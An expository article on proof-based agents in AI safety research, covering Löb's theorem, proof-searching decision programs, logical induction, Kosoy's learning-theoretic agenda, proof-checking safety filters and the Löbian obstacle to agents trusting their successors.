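# Proof-based methods in agent research and AI safety after the turn to learning theory

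## What proof-based agents are, and why researchers moved to learning theory

Proof-based methods in AI safety use mathematical proof, rather than testing or statistics, to determine what an artificial agent will do or ought to do. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In the early 2010s, the best-known work of this kind came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit whose researchers studied idealised programs that act only on what they can prove. From about 2016, much of that effort moved to theories based on probability and learning, though researchers still used proof for other purposes. The early work relied on a few results in logic published between 1931 and 1955, which also caused much of its difficulty.

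### Formal systems and coded programs

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the counting numbers. Two of them govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(y) means the number after y. Since 1 is S(0), the second axiom turns 1 + 1 into S(1 + 0), and the first turns that into S(1), which is 2. Every proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. A short program can check such a list mechanically.

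A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true. Mathematicians generally accept that PA is sound. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is sound, it cannot prove every true statement about numbers.

His method was to turn statements into numbers, much as a computer stores any text as a string of digits that can be read as one long number. Once every formula and every proof has its number, "p is the code of a correct proof of the formula with code x" becomes an arithmetical relation between two numbers, like "p is a multiple of x". So for each sentence φ, PA contains another sentence meaning "some number codes a proof of φ". Logicians write this sentence as □φ and call the symbol □ the provability box. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, stresses an easily missed distinction between "PA proves φ", which is a statement people make about PA from outside, and □φ, which is a sentence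 of PA and can be used inside PA's own proofs.

The same coding works for programs, because source code is text and a finished run is a finite record of steps. "This program halts and outputs 1" therefore becomes a sentence about numbers, which PA may be able to prove. A program can also contain a coded reference to its own source, through a trick called quining. Together, these facts let a program search for proofs about its own output.

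### Löb's theorem

Gödel built a sentence that amounts to "This sentence has no proof in PA". If PA proved it, the sentence would be false. So if PA is sound, the sentence has no proof and is therefore true. His second incompleteness theorem applies the idea to consistency, the property of never proving a contradiction such as 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ"), then PA already proves φ. This result, Löb's theorem, means that PA can prove the implication only for sentences it can prove anyway. PA therefore cannot establish the soundness of its own proofs, even one sentence at a time, by proving □φ → φ for each φ.

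Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* gives an everyday version of the proof. Let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then I am Santa Claus." Suppose S is provable. Then combining a proof of S with the fact that S is provable gives a proof that I am Santa Claus. If whatever is provable is true, then I am Santa Claus. This reasoning shows that if S is provable, I am Santa Claus, which is what S asserts. So S is proved, and it follows that I am Santa Claus. The only faulty step is the harmless-looking assumption that if "I am Santa Claus" is provable, it is true. If PA could prove that assumption for every sentence, it would prove every sentence.

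The real proof follows the same path. It needs three facts about the box, which Löb himself isolated:

- (a) If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- (b) PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), so proofs can be chained.
- (c) PA proves □φ → □□φ, which is fact (a) carried out inside PA.

It also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma, which supplies self-referring sentences like S. Now assume that PA proves □φ → φ. The steps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* also sets them out, are these:

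1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ for which PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. Applying (a) and then (b) twice to the left-to-right half gives □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. Fact (c) gives □ψ → □□ψ, so PA proves □ψ → □φ.
4. With the assumption □φ → φ, PA proves □ψ → φ.
5. That is the right-hand side of step 1, so PA proves ψ, and by (a) it proves □ψ.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give φ.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case where φ is 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to the consistency of PA, and if PA proved it, PA would prove 0 = 1.

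### A program that acts on proofs

A proof-based agent is a program that chooses its action according to which statements it finds a proof of. Five lines are enough for a simple one:

```
def agent():
    for (action, payoff) in all pairs, highest payoff first:
        if provable("agent() = action implies world() = payoff"):
            return action
    return 2
```

Here world() is a second program, which calls agent() and computes the resulting payoff. The agent has the source code of both. The design closely follows one from a 2010 blog post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, which applied it to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. In this problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. In the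 program, the prediction is another call to agent(). If agent() returns 1 (one box), world() returns 1,000,000; if agent() returns 2 (both boxes), world() returns 1,000. Both implications are easy to prove, and the search reaches the larger payoff first, so the agent takes one box.

The agent is deterministic and will return 1, so "agent() = 2" is false, and a false premise implies anything. The search still doesn't find a proof that taking both boxes pays 1,001,000, because the agent would act on that proof and return 2. The premise would then be true but the payoff would not be 1,001,000, so PA would have proved a falsehood. As long as PA is sound, the agent receives the payoff stated in whichever proof it acts on.

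Slightly different designs fail badly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". Suppose P has a proof. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5. This makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the 10 and a false premise implies anything. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem PA proves P. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

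A longer search does not help the agent, since it only makes the bad proof easier to reach. The five-line program would take the $10 here, because it checks the highest payoff first and the proof that taking the $10 yields 10 is short. Much of the research on proof-based agents was about which details like these matter.

Nobody expected to run these programs on real problems. In the comments under the 2010 post, its author called them "completely impractical". Researchers were drawn to them because questions about them have exact answers. In a primer introduced by MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explained that the institute was interested in Löb's theorem because it captures a kind of self-reference in which an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. This happens when an agent considers rewriting itself, the subject of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*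 (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), where Löb's theorem is an obstacle to trusting a successor's proofs. It also happens in decisions like Newcomb's problem, and when two programs read each other's code and must decide whether to cooperate.

The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate an agent and its world into formulas built from boxes and ordinary connectives. The logic of these formulas is decidable, which means a program can always determine whether a given formula is a theorem. A researcher can therefore calculate exactly what an agent would do with unlimited time to search for proofs, even though nobody could run such an agent.

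### The turn

The assumption of unlimited time was also the models' first weakness. A search for a proof that does not exist never ends, so theorists either cap the length of the proofs or give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any program will stop. Benson-Tilsen (2014) used a halting oracle. A cap makes the search finite but not feasible. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 texts of 100 symbols, and proofs about real programs are much longer. Cleverer searches are far faster than checking every text, but the models did not specify how much faster, or what an agent should do while it searched.

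The other weakness was that until a proof-based agent finds a proof of a statement, it has no way to treat the statement as more or less likely. Ordinary probability theory cannot supply these degrees of confidence, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then every statement implies that fact, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before computing anything. The theory was made for uncertainty that thinking cannot resolve, such as how a coin will land, and it cannot represent uncertainty about the result of a calculation.

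*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offered a way round this by treating a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A slow theorem-prover feeds in proofs day by day. The prices form a logical inductor if no trading strategy that an efficient program could carry out can make unlimited profit from them while risking only limited funds.

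A surprising amount follows from that one condition. Suppose the market kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for ever larger n. A trader could sell one share each day, pay out a dollar about one time in ten, and gain an average of 20 cents a day indefinitely. So the price has to settle near 10 cents, provided no efficient method predicts the digits. Or suppose two claims exclude each other, such as "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1", and both sell at 60 cents. A trader who sells both collects $1.20 and owes at most $1. If such mispricing continued, any trader able to recognise these pairs could make unlimited profits, so the two prices must eventually add up to no more than about $1, often long before anyone can run the programs. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that logical inductors come to trust their own future beliefs, a form of self-trust that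 Löb's theorem rules out for PA.

Proof still supplies the data, as experiments do for a scientist, but reasoning about what has not yet been proved is a matter of learning. The computing problem also remains. The algorithm is computable, but Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical" because it wastes resources, its guarantees hold only in the long run with poor bounds on how long, and it does not make decisions.

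The institute's priorities were shifting in the same months. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) had listed logical uncertainty, decision theory and self-improving agents among its main problems. In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that half its team, including LaVictoire, would spend at least a year mostly on machine learning systems. That July, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) promised a "major breakthrough in logical uncertainty" within weeks and credited it to the older agenda. The move towards learning therefore came from both the new focus on machine learning and the older logical programme. A wiki page titled *Löb’s theorem* dates the institute's heavy interest in the theorem to "maybe 2011 to 2016" and adds that it mattered much less after logical induction. This is one contributor's recollection, but it fits the announcements. Not all the old problems had been solved,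 since Demski and Garrabrant still counted trust between an agent and its successor as open in 2019.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whom MIRI supported, went further and began from learning. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) dates her first description of the programme to 2018. She told the interviewer Will Petillo that it starts from the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. AIXI is uncomputable, so this starting point was no more practical than PA. But Kosoy seeks a different kind of result, typically a bound on regret, which is the reward an agent loses because it had to learn its environment instead of knowing it from the start. If one slot machine pays a dollar 60% of the time and another 40%, a gambler who spends 100 of 1,000 plays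 on the worse one has an expected regret of $20. A regret bound limits this loss in every environment of some class. Unlike the five-line agent, a learner with such a bound doesn't need the world's source code before it can do anything.

MIRI later turned mainly to public outreach and policy because, as Kosoy described it to Petillo, it believed too little time remained to finish the theory. Researchers meanwhile kept using proofs for other purposes. Game theorists kept studying programs that cooperate because each can prove that the other will. FairBot is the standard example. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have now formalised such arguments in Lean, software that checks proofs. Other researchers want a certificate that an AI system will meet a safety specification, given a mathematical model of its surroundings. Language models have also begun to write machine-checkable proofs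 about mathematics and software.

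## Choosing whether logic models the agent's reasoning or checks its output

A designer can use logic to model the agent's own reasoning, so that the agent's beliefs are axioms and theorems and its decisions follow from what it proves. The five-line agent for Newcomb's problem works this way. Alternatively, the agent can be any system, such as a trained neural network, while a separate program checks a proof about its code, its plan or its next action. Safety certificates are an example of this second use.

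*Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) gives a simple example of reasoning by proof. A truck's computer holds as axioms that nothing higher than 2 metres can pass through a tunnel and that the truck is 3 metres high. From these axioms and a little arithmetic, a theorem prover derives that the truck cannot pass, so the computer should look for another route. Researchers still study programs that reason by proof, such as DupocBot(k) in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), which cooperates with another program if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate.

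Bolander calls this the internal view of a logical theory. On the external view, people use the theory to describe an agent that may have no logic in it. An engineer can say that a thermostat "knows" the heat must come on when the room is cold, although nothing inside the thermostat represents that fact. The external view is useful for verifying computer systems. A proof checker does more than describe the agent, because its result determines whether the agent may act.

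### One valve, two controllers

Suppose a tank overflows above 100 litres. Once a minute, a controller decides whether to open the inlet valve for the next minute, which adds at most 8 litres. The level sensor is accurate to within 2 litres, and no other pipe feeds the tank.

In the first version, the controller holds these facts as axioms and opens the valve if it can prove that the tank will not overflow in the next minute. If the sensor reads 85, the true level is at most 87 and will rise to at most 95, so a proof exists and the valve opens. If the sensor reads 93, the level could reach 103, so no proof exists and the valve stays shut.

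Planning an hour ahead is harder, because the outcome depends on the controller's own later decisions. The controller can prove that it will not open the valve without first finding a proof that opening it is safe. To conclude that its later decisions will be safe, it must infer "opening is safe" from "there is a proof that opening is safe". That step has the form □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem the controller can prove it only when it can already prove φ. It therefore cannot prove in advance that decisions will be safe if they depend on readings it has not yet seen. Research on tiling aims to overcome the same difficulty between an agent and its successor.

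In the second version, a neural network trained on the plant's records proposes when to open the valve. A filter, a few lines of code between the network and the valve, lets a proposal through only if the sensor reads 90 or less. The designers prove by induction that a tank that starts at or below 100 litres never overflows. The level does not rise in any minute when the valve stays shut. If the valve opens, the reading is at most 90, so the true level is at most 92 and ends the minute at 100 or less. This proof covers every future decision and does not depend on how the network works. For plans too complicated for one fixed test, the network could attach a proof to each plan, and the filter would become a proof checker.

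| What the version assumes | The controller reasons by proof | A filter checks the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | The controller's axioms must be true, and to plan ahead it must also trust its own later proofs. | The designers must trust the formal system they use. Neither the network nor the filter has to prove that it is sound. |
| Computing power | The controller must find a proof within the minute. | Someone must find a proof, perhaps months in advance. Checking it is quick. |
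| Self-knowledge | To plan ahead, the controller needs a description of its own code. | The designers need the filter's code. The network needs no description of itself. |

Both versions fail if the sensor sticks, because both proofs assume that it works. With the filter, a network that never proposes opening the inlet valve also passes every check and leaves the tank empty. The filter works only because keeping the inlet valve shut is a harmless default. With a pressure-relief valve, opening and staying shut can both cause damage, so blocking bad proposals would not be enough.

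### Logics for agents that reason about themselves

An agent that reasons by proof often needs facts about its own knowledge. If the sensor sends no reading, the controller has to recognize that it does not know the level before it can request a reading. Demski and Garrabrant treat reasoning about oneself as unavoidable for any agent that is part of the world it acts on. Logicians write Kφ for "the agent knows φ" and Bφ for "the agent believes φ", and their standard logics are S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that both logics become inconsistent if the agent can form self-referential sentences.

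The argument repeats the proof of Löb's theorem with belief in place of provability. In KD45 the agent believes every theorem of the logic, believes what follows from its beliefs, and believes that it believes φ whenever it believes φ (positive introspection). These properties match the three facts about the provability box, so adding a sentence ψ equivalent to "if I believe ψ, then φ" makes Löb's theorem hold for belief. But KD45 also has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, and the agent believes this axiom. Just as PA would prove 0 = 1 if it proved its own consistency, the agent must then believe a contradiction, which the axiom rules out.

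S5 fails in even fewer steps. Its axiom Kφ → φ says that whatever the agent knows is true. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so S5 would prove every sentence. Ahrenbach finds the same fault in S4, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka used for knowledge, and in Kraus and Lehmann's combined logic of knowledge and belief.

In ordinary use these logics are consistent, because they cannot express ψ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) explains that propositional modal logic, the family they belong to, has no equivalent of the diagonal lemma. Researchers still use them. For instance, *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) uses KD45 and S5 to study sentences that can be true but that an agent cannot know. Ahrenbach replies that people can reason about self-referential sentences, so a logic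 for human-like agents should include them. He adds that game theorists already rely on one self-referential notion, common knowledge. On this definition, φ is common knowledge if φ is true and everybody knows that φ is common knowledge. This second point is weak, because Löb's sentence puts the claim about itself in an if-clause, which the definition of common knowledge does not do, and S5 stays consistent when common knowledge is added.

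Ahrenbach's repair removes positive introspection and also negative introspection ("if I do not know φ, I know that I do not"), from which positive introspection can follow. He keeps the axioms that knowledge is true, that knowledge implies belief and that beliefs are consistent, and adds a modest condition to each of his two logics. In one, an agent that believes φ does not also believe that it fails to know φ. In the other, which is weaker, it does not *know* that it fails to know φ. He rejects the stronger condition that an agent believes it knows whatever it believes, because that would bring positive introspection back. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in either logic.

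Another self-referential sentence still produces a contradiction in both logics. Let κ be equivalent to "I do not know κ". If the agent knew κ, then κ would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know κ. Since κ asserts exactly this, the logic has proved κ. But the agent knows every theorem, so it does know κ. This contradiction, the knower paradox, requires only the principles that knowledge is true and that the agent knows every theorem. Ahrenbach keeps both principles, so his logics are consistent only if they cannot express κ, which is the kind of restriction he objects to in S5. *Languages with Self-Reference II* recounts that Montague and Thomason had already shown plausible-looking formal theories of knowledge and belief to be inconsistent.

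Bolander starts from a richer language, in which K applies to the names of sentences. An agent can then express thoughts such as "some of my beliefs are false", which it could not do if K attached directly to formulas, as "not" does. To keep the language consistent, Bolander draws a graph with an arrow from each sentence to the sentences it refers to. Self-referential sentences lie on loops, and the designer can exclude them or weaken the logic so that they cause no contradiction.

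### Kosoy's objections to starting from logic

Even with a consistent logic, a designer would need a reason to build an agent's reasoning out of it. Vanessa Kosoy doubted that there was one, and drew four contrasts between learning theory and what she called "logic-AI":

- Learning theory begins with properties that a good agent should have, such as a low regret bound. Logic-AI usually begins by assuming a particular agent made of logic.
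- Learning theory lends itself to analysing computing costs. Logic-AI often uses models that are intractable or even uncomputable.
- Learning theory deals with things that an agent can observe or that a finite procedure can construct. Logic-AI often deals with unobservable and infinite things, which Kosoy considers a philosophical error.
- Learning theory emphasises induction, or generalising from data, while logic-AI emphasises deduction.

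The first contrast is also a difference in research strategy, which *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes as "desiderata-first" versus "algorithms-first".

The objections are strong against a controller that reasons by proof, but most do not apply to the filter on the valve. Its designers began with a required property, the filter does one comparison a minute, and the proof is a short, finite text. Only the last objection applies, because the filter does not learn from data and so will not adjust if someone fits a wider pipe.

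Kosoy later noticed that logic was reappearing in her own work. In one of her models, called Turing reinforcement learning, the agent can run programs on an attached computer, and its beliefs about what those programs will output are in effect beliefs about mathematics. In another, one hypothesis can imply another, and two can be joined by "and" or "or", though there is no "not". She concluded that researchers might be able to use learning theory to find out which logic an intelligent agent needs, instead of guessing it in advance. She expected this logic to be restricted to finite, constructible objects and thought the restriction was probably how it would avoid Gödel's paradoxes, but she had not worked out the details.

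### Learning from logic before acting

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, debated this with Kosoy online in 2019. He argued that although an agent ultimately needs reward rather than accurate predictions of what it will see next, it should still practise prediction, because it gets constant feedback and what it learns helps it to act. Demski thought logic could play a similar role. An agent can set itself puzzles without any new data from the world, and so improve the methods it will later use on real problems.

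Demski's main example was chess. Once an agent understands the rules, it should be able to become good by thinking, while playing few real games. Learning theory ordinarily expects a learner to make mistakes before it does well, but an agent that learns from logic has what Demski calls "lots of tries" before its first real one.

Kosoy asked what the puzzles were supposed to achieve. She judges agents by regret, which depends only on reward. She considers prediction useful because the algorithms she uses to prove regret bounds rely on predictive models. She knew of no comparable result for logic. She also pointed out that an agent needs training data to discover the rules of chess. Demski agreed, but replied that the data might be enough to learn the rules and still far too little to learn to play well.

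She did accept that thinking ahead can help, and showed how her Turing model could account for it. Suppose a short program describes the tank's pipes correctly but takes ten minutes to run, which is too slow for a decision every minute. A much longer program gives the same answers in a second. The controller could learn the short program from a few observations, but the long one is so complex that it would need a vast number of sensor readings to learn it. However, before observing, the controller can use its spare time to run both programs and learn that they agree, without proving any theorems. After that it can act on the fast one.

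By the end of their discussion, neither Demski nor Kosoy was defending an agent that runs on proofs. Demski said he meant that an agent could learn about programs too slow to run by practising on ones it can run, not that it must use logic to do so. They still disagreed about whether formal logic is the right way to study this kind of learning. For agents that can read each other's source code, for example, Kosoy thought that having them prove theorems was "poorly motivated". She preferred to study a population of learners that meet in pairs and gradually learn to interpret code.

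### Logic as a test for learning systems

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had another reason to keep logic. In Arbital's *Learning and logic*, he notes that machine learning usually needs a score the learner can observe, such as accuracy or reward, but people also want machines to do things that have no such score, such as finding the mass of the Higgs boson. The simplest examples come from logic. Suppose a program f is easy to write down but far too slow to run, and the task is to find a y for which f(x, y) = 1. The goal is precise, but nobody can check an answer by running f.

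Christiano did not want the learner to think in logic. Someone who learns how X, Y and Z are ordered would do better to picture them on a line than to store every inequality. He also did not want to train a system on easy sentences and hope it would also be right about hard ones, where nobody could tell if it was wrong.

His tentative proposal was a game between two learners. The first assigns probabilities to logical sentences, and the second earns reward by exposing inconsistencies. Suppose the first gives "φ" a probability of 70%, "φ and ψ" 30%, and "φ and not ψ" 20%. The last two should add up to 70%, not 50%, so the second learner wins the round. It can also win by showing that the first learner gives different probabilities to obviously equivalent sentences, rates a general claim as more likely than the same claim combined with one of its instances, or gives an observed fact a probability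 below 100%. A learner that passed every challenge would have fully coherent probabilities.

No learner will ever pass every challenge, so the result depends on which ones the second learner picks. If it spends its time on irrelevant sentences, the first learner may remain badly wrong about the one that matters. Christiano had no good solution, and wrote that without one "the whole thing is useless". He still preferred this problem to the search for a clean theory of logical uncertainty. He doubted that such a theory existed, and was no longer sure which theorems to look for next. He saw a clear need for methods that work at scale, which would be more pressing if controlling AI became a serious problem soon. He also expected practical work to inform theory more than the reverse.

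A proof checker solves part of Christiano's problem because it can confirm an answer to a hard question whenever someone finds a proof, but it cannot score a probability assigned to a sentence that nobody has proved or refuted.

### Questions for a designer

- Can anyone state the requirement precisely enough to prove it? "The level stays at or below 100 litres" is precise enough. "The controller does what the operators would want" is not, and a checker cannot test it.
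- Who will find the proof, and by when? If engineers can find it before the system runs, a slow search does little harm. If the agent must find it between one decision and the next, the search may not finish in time.
- What happens when there is no proof? A checker needs a fallback action that is safe in every situation where it might refuse.
- Does the safety argument depend on the system's own later proofs? If it does, Löb's theorem stands in the way. The designers of the valve's filter avoided this by testing the sensor reading directly.
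- Will anyone react to how the agent decides, as well as to what it does? Nobody needs to know how the valve's controller reasons. But when DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each cooperates because it can prove something about how the other decides, so the proof search has to be part of the agent.

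## Proving that a successor agent can be trusted

Suppose the valve controller that reasons by proof can also design its own replacement, a faster program that will find better schedules for filling the tank. It should install the replacement only if it can prove that the replacement will never let the tank overflow. It has to prove this solely from how the replacement makes decisions. It cannot check the decisions one at a time, because there is no end to them, and a controller that could work them all out beforehand would not need the replacement.

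Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people cannot foresee in detail what a greater intelligence will do. They hoped to design agents that tile, meaning that each agent approves successors that reason and choose as it does, like a pattern repeating across a tiled floor. An agent that rewrites itself, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, is a special case in which the successor is a later version of the same agent.

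### The Löbian obstacle

Let T be the controller's formal system, which includes PA, and let Safe(b) be the sentence "action b will not make the tank overflow". The controller and its replacement both use T and take an action b only after finding a proof of Safe(b), but the replacement searches faster. To approve it, the controller would like to argue as follows:

1. If the replacement takes action b, it has found a proof of Safe(b), so □Safe(b) is true.
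2. If □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
3. Therefore every action that the replacement takes is safe.

The controller can verify step 1 by reading the replacement's code. Step 2 is the inference that kept it from planning an hour ahead, and here it needs step 2 for every b, because it does not know which actions the replacement will choose. If T is consistent, it cannot prove step 2 for every b, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle. Let b be "open the inlet valve and leave it open", which T proves to be unsafe. If T also proved □Safe(b) → Safe(b), then by Löb's theorem it would prove Safe(b) and be inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so the controller would approve any action.

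If the replacement gives the controller a proof of Safe(b), the controller can check each line and reach Safe(b) for itself. The difficulty is in trusting proofs that nobody has written yet. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling, likewise distinguishes accepting another agent's judgement about one action from delegating to that agent. Delegating is harder because it means affirming in advance every judgement the agent might make.

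### Three generations of weaker systems

The controller can get past step 2 if its successor uses a weaker system. Let PA(1) be PA with an extra axiom for each property φ: for every number n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n). A controller using PA(1) can therefore trust a successor's proofs in PA. Let PA(2) be PA(1) with the same kind of axioms about PA(1). Neither system has these axioms about itself, so Löb's theorem causes no contradiction.

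The first generation reasons in PA(2) and designs a second that acts only on proofs in PA(1). Under the axioms of PA(2), such proofs are correct, so the first generation can complete step 2 and approve the design. The second generation also needs a proof in PA(1) before it builds a third, so the first can trust that decision too.

The second generation reasons in PA(1). In the same way, it can approve a third that acts only on proofs in PA.

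The third has only PA, so it cannot approve a successor that uses PA. It could approve one that uses a fragment of PA with restricted induction, but that successor would be weaker still.

Each generation can justify less than its parent could. Suppose a pump is safe to switch on unless a certain program finds a contradiction in PA. The second generation can switch the pump on because it reasons in PA(1), which proves that PA is consistent. The third reasons only in PA, which cannot prove its own consistency, so it must refuse, although nothing about the pump has changed. The example is artificial, but the designers wanted successors that were more capable than their parents, and this chain produces less capable ones.

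Starting at a higher level only delays the problem. If an agent begins with PA(100), its line of successors reaches PA after a hundred generations. Mathematicians can define a level above all the finite ones, where an agent can trust PA(n) for every n, but its first successor must then use PA(n) for some particular n. Any descending sequence of such levels ends after finitely many steps, however high it starts.

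### Two constructions that keep their strength

According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined their results at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. They offered two constructions in which each agent in an infinite sequence can justify building the next, without the agents' strength falling below a set level.

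The first uses an infinite list of systems, U(0), U(1), U(2), .... Each U(n) is PA plus axioms stating that if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then whatever U(n+1) proves is true. ZFC is the standard set of axioms for mathematics. For any particular n, U(n) can check the condition by calculation. So U(n) trusts U(n+1), which trusts U(n+2), and so on.

The list is consistent as long as ZFC is, although Löb's theorem seems to forbid this. Suppose ZFC did contain a contradiction, and K were the first number to code a proof of one. From K onward the condition would fail and the extra axioms would assert nothing, so U(K) would be as sound as PA. U(K−1) would trust only a sound system, so it would also be sound, and so on back to U(0). ZFC can prove all of this, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, U(0) is consistent". Now suppose U(0) proved a contradiction. ZFC could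 then prove that U(0) is inconsistent, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

These systems are consistent but unsound, meaning that they prove some false sentences. In one example, some agent in the line must press a button once, at any time. An agent may leave the job to others if it proves that a later agent will press the button. Agent n knows that agent n+1 will either press the button or find a proof that a later agent will. Since U(n) trusts U(n+1), agent n can prove that some later agent presses the button, so it does not press the button itself. Every agent reasons this way, so none of them ever presses it.

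*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) discusses this failure, the procrastination paradox. In the paper's model, simple ways of increasing an agent's trust in its later versions let it put off an important task forever, and simple ways of reducing that trust stop it from modifying itself. Only certain goals are affected. "The tank never overflows" is a safer goal than "someone eventually presses the button", because if the tank did overflow in a fully specified simulation, Peano arithmetic (PA) could confirm it by calculation, and no consistent extension of PA could prove that it didn't.

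The other construction, Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, avoids false proofs. Every agent uses the same system, which has an extra symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Under its special axioms, if the system proves a statement about κ, and κ is above zero, then the statement holds with κ−1 in place of κ. Agents aim to keep the tank safe for κ generations, and the controller knows that its replacement will act only on proofs that this will happen. By the axioms, the tank will then stay safe for κ−1 generations after the replacement takes over. Including the current generation, that makes κ generations, so the controller meets its own standard and can approve a replacement that uses exactly the same system.

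Löb's theorem does not apply, because the axioms let the system infer only a slightly weaker version of a statement it has proved. The axioms are also true for every value of κ. They are vacuously true when κ is 0, and if the system is sound for one value of κ, the axioms are true for the next.

The drawback is that the agent has an odd goal. The designers can let κ be as large as they like and conclude that the tank is safe forever, but the agent can conclude only that it is safe for κ generations. In the discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one reader suspected that some much later agent would discover that κ had run out and have to stop building successors. The reply was that no agent ever discovers anything about κ, so each can always build another.

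### Using probabilities

Ahrenbach's logics, described above, block Löb's theorem by giving up positive introspection. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried giving up certainty instead. Their 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, describes a system that gives every sentence φ, including sentences about P, a probability P(φ). If P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions, the system is certain that it does. For example, if it gives rain a probability of 0.3, it is certain that this probability is between 0.29 and 0.31, though it need not be certain of the exact figure.

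That small gap in what the system can determine about its own probabilities prevents a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, say 0.4, the system would assign probability 1 to "P(G) is less than 0.5", which is G itself, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, say 0.6, the system would assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0. The only value left is exactly 0.5, where the system cannot determine whether P(G) is slightly less than 0.5. Christiano and colleagues proved that a P of this kind exists.

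No program can compute it, though, because its probabilities must respect every logical relation between sentences of arithmetic. An agent also needs more than almost exact knowledge of its own probabilities to trust a successor, since those probabilities may be badly wrong about the tank. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, calls the result a "partial circumvention" of the Löbian obstacle.

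### Reflection inside a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, built a version that runs on a computer, using HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). This logic allows general statements about functions and sets. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version.

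If no update may change the replacement mechanism, the designers have to verify that mechanism only once. They must establish that its proof checker accepts only valid proofs and that valid proofs have true conclusions. For each update, the mechanism requires a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and checks that its own code is unchanged. An update that changes the mechanism brings back the Löbian obstacle, because the old version must then trust proofs that some future mechanism will accept.

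Fallenstein and Kumar describe HOL inside HOL, and call the copy inner HOL and the original outer HOL. They add to outer HOL the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by the usual ways of building bigger sets. Inner HOL lacks this assumption. The assumption makes it possible to build a model of inner HOL within outer HOL, meaning a collection of sets in which every inner statement is true or false. Earlier work had shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every such model. Fallenstein and Kumar's software builds a particular model in which inner statements mean the same as their outer counterparts. Combining this model with the earlier result gives the theorem "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". The software, about 1,800 lines of code supported by 1,000 lines of proof script, produces such a theorem for almost any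 φ, even if φ is false.

A single assumption provides only one level of trust, because proofs in inner HOL cannot use it. Trusting proofs that assume one inaccessible cardinal requires assuming two, the larger containing the smaller, so the result is again a chain of weaker systems, each assuming fewer cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar handle this with a method similar to the use of κ. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Each update uses up one cardinal but also reduces the number of remaining updates by one, so every version can use the same argument to approve the next.

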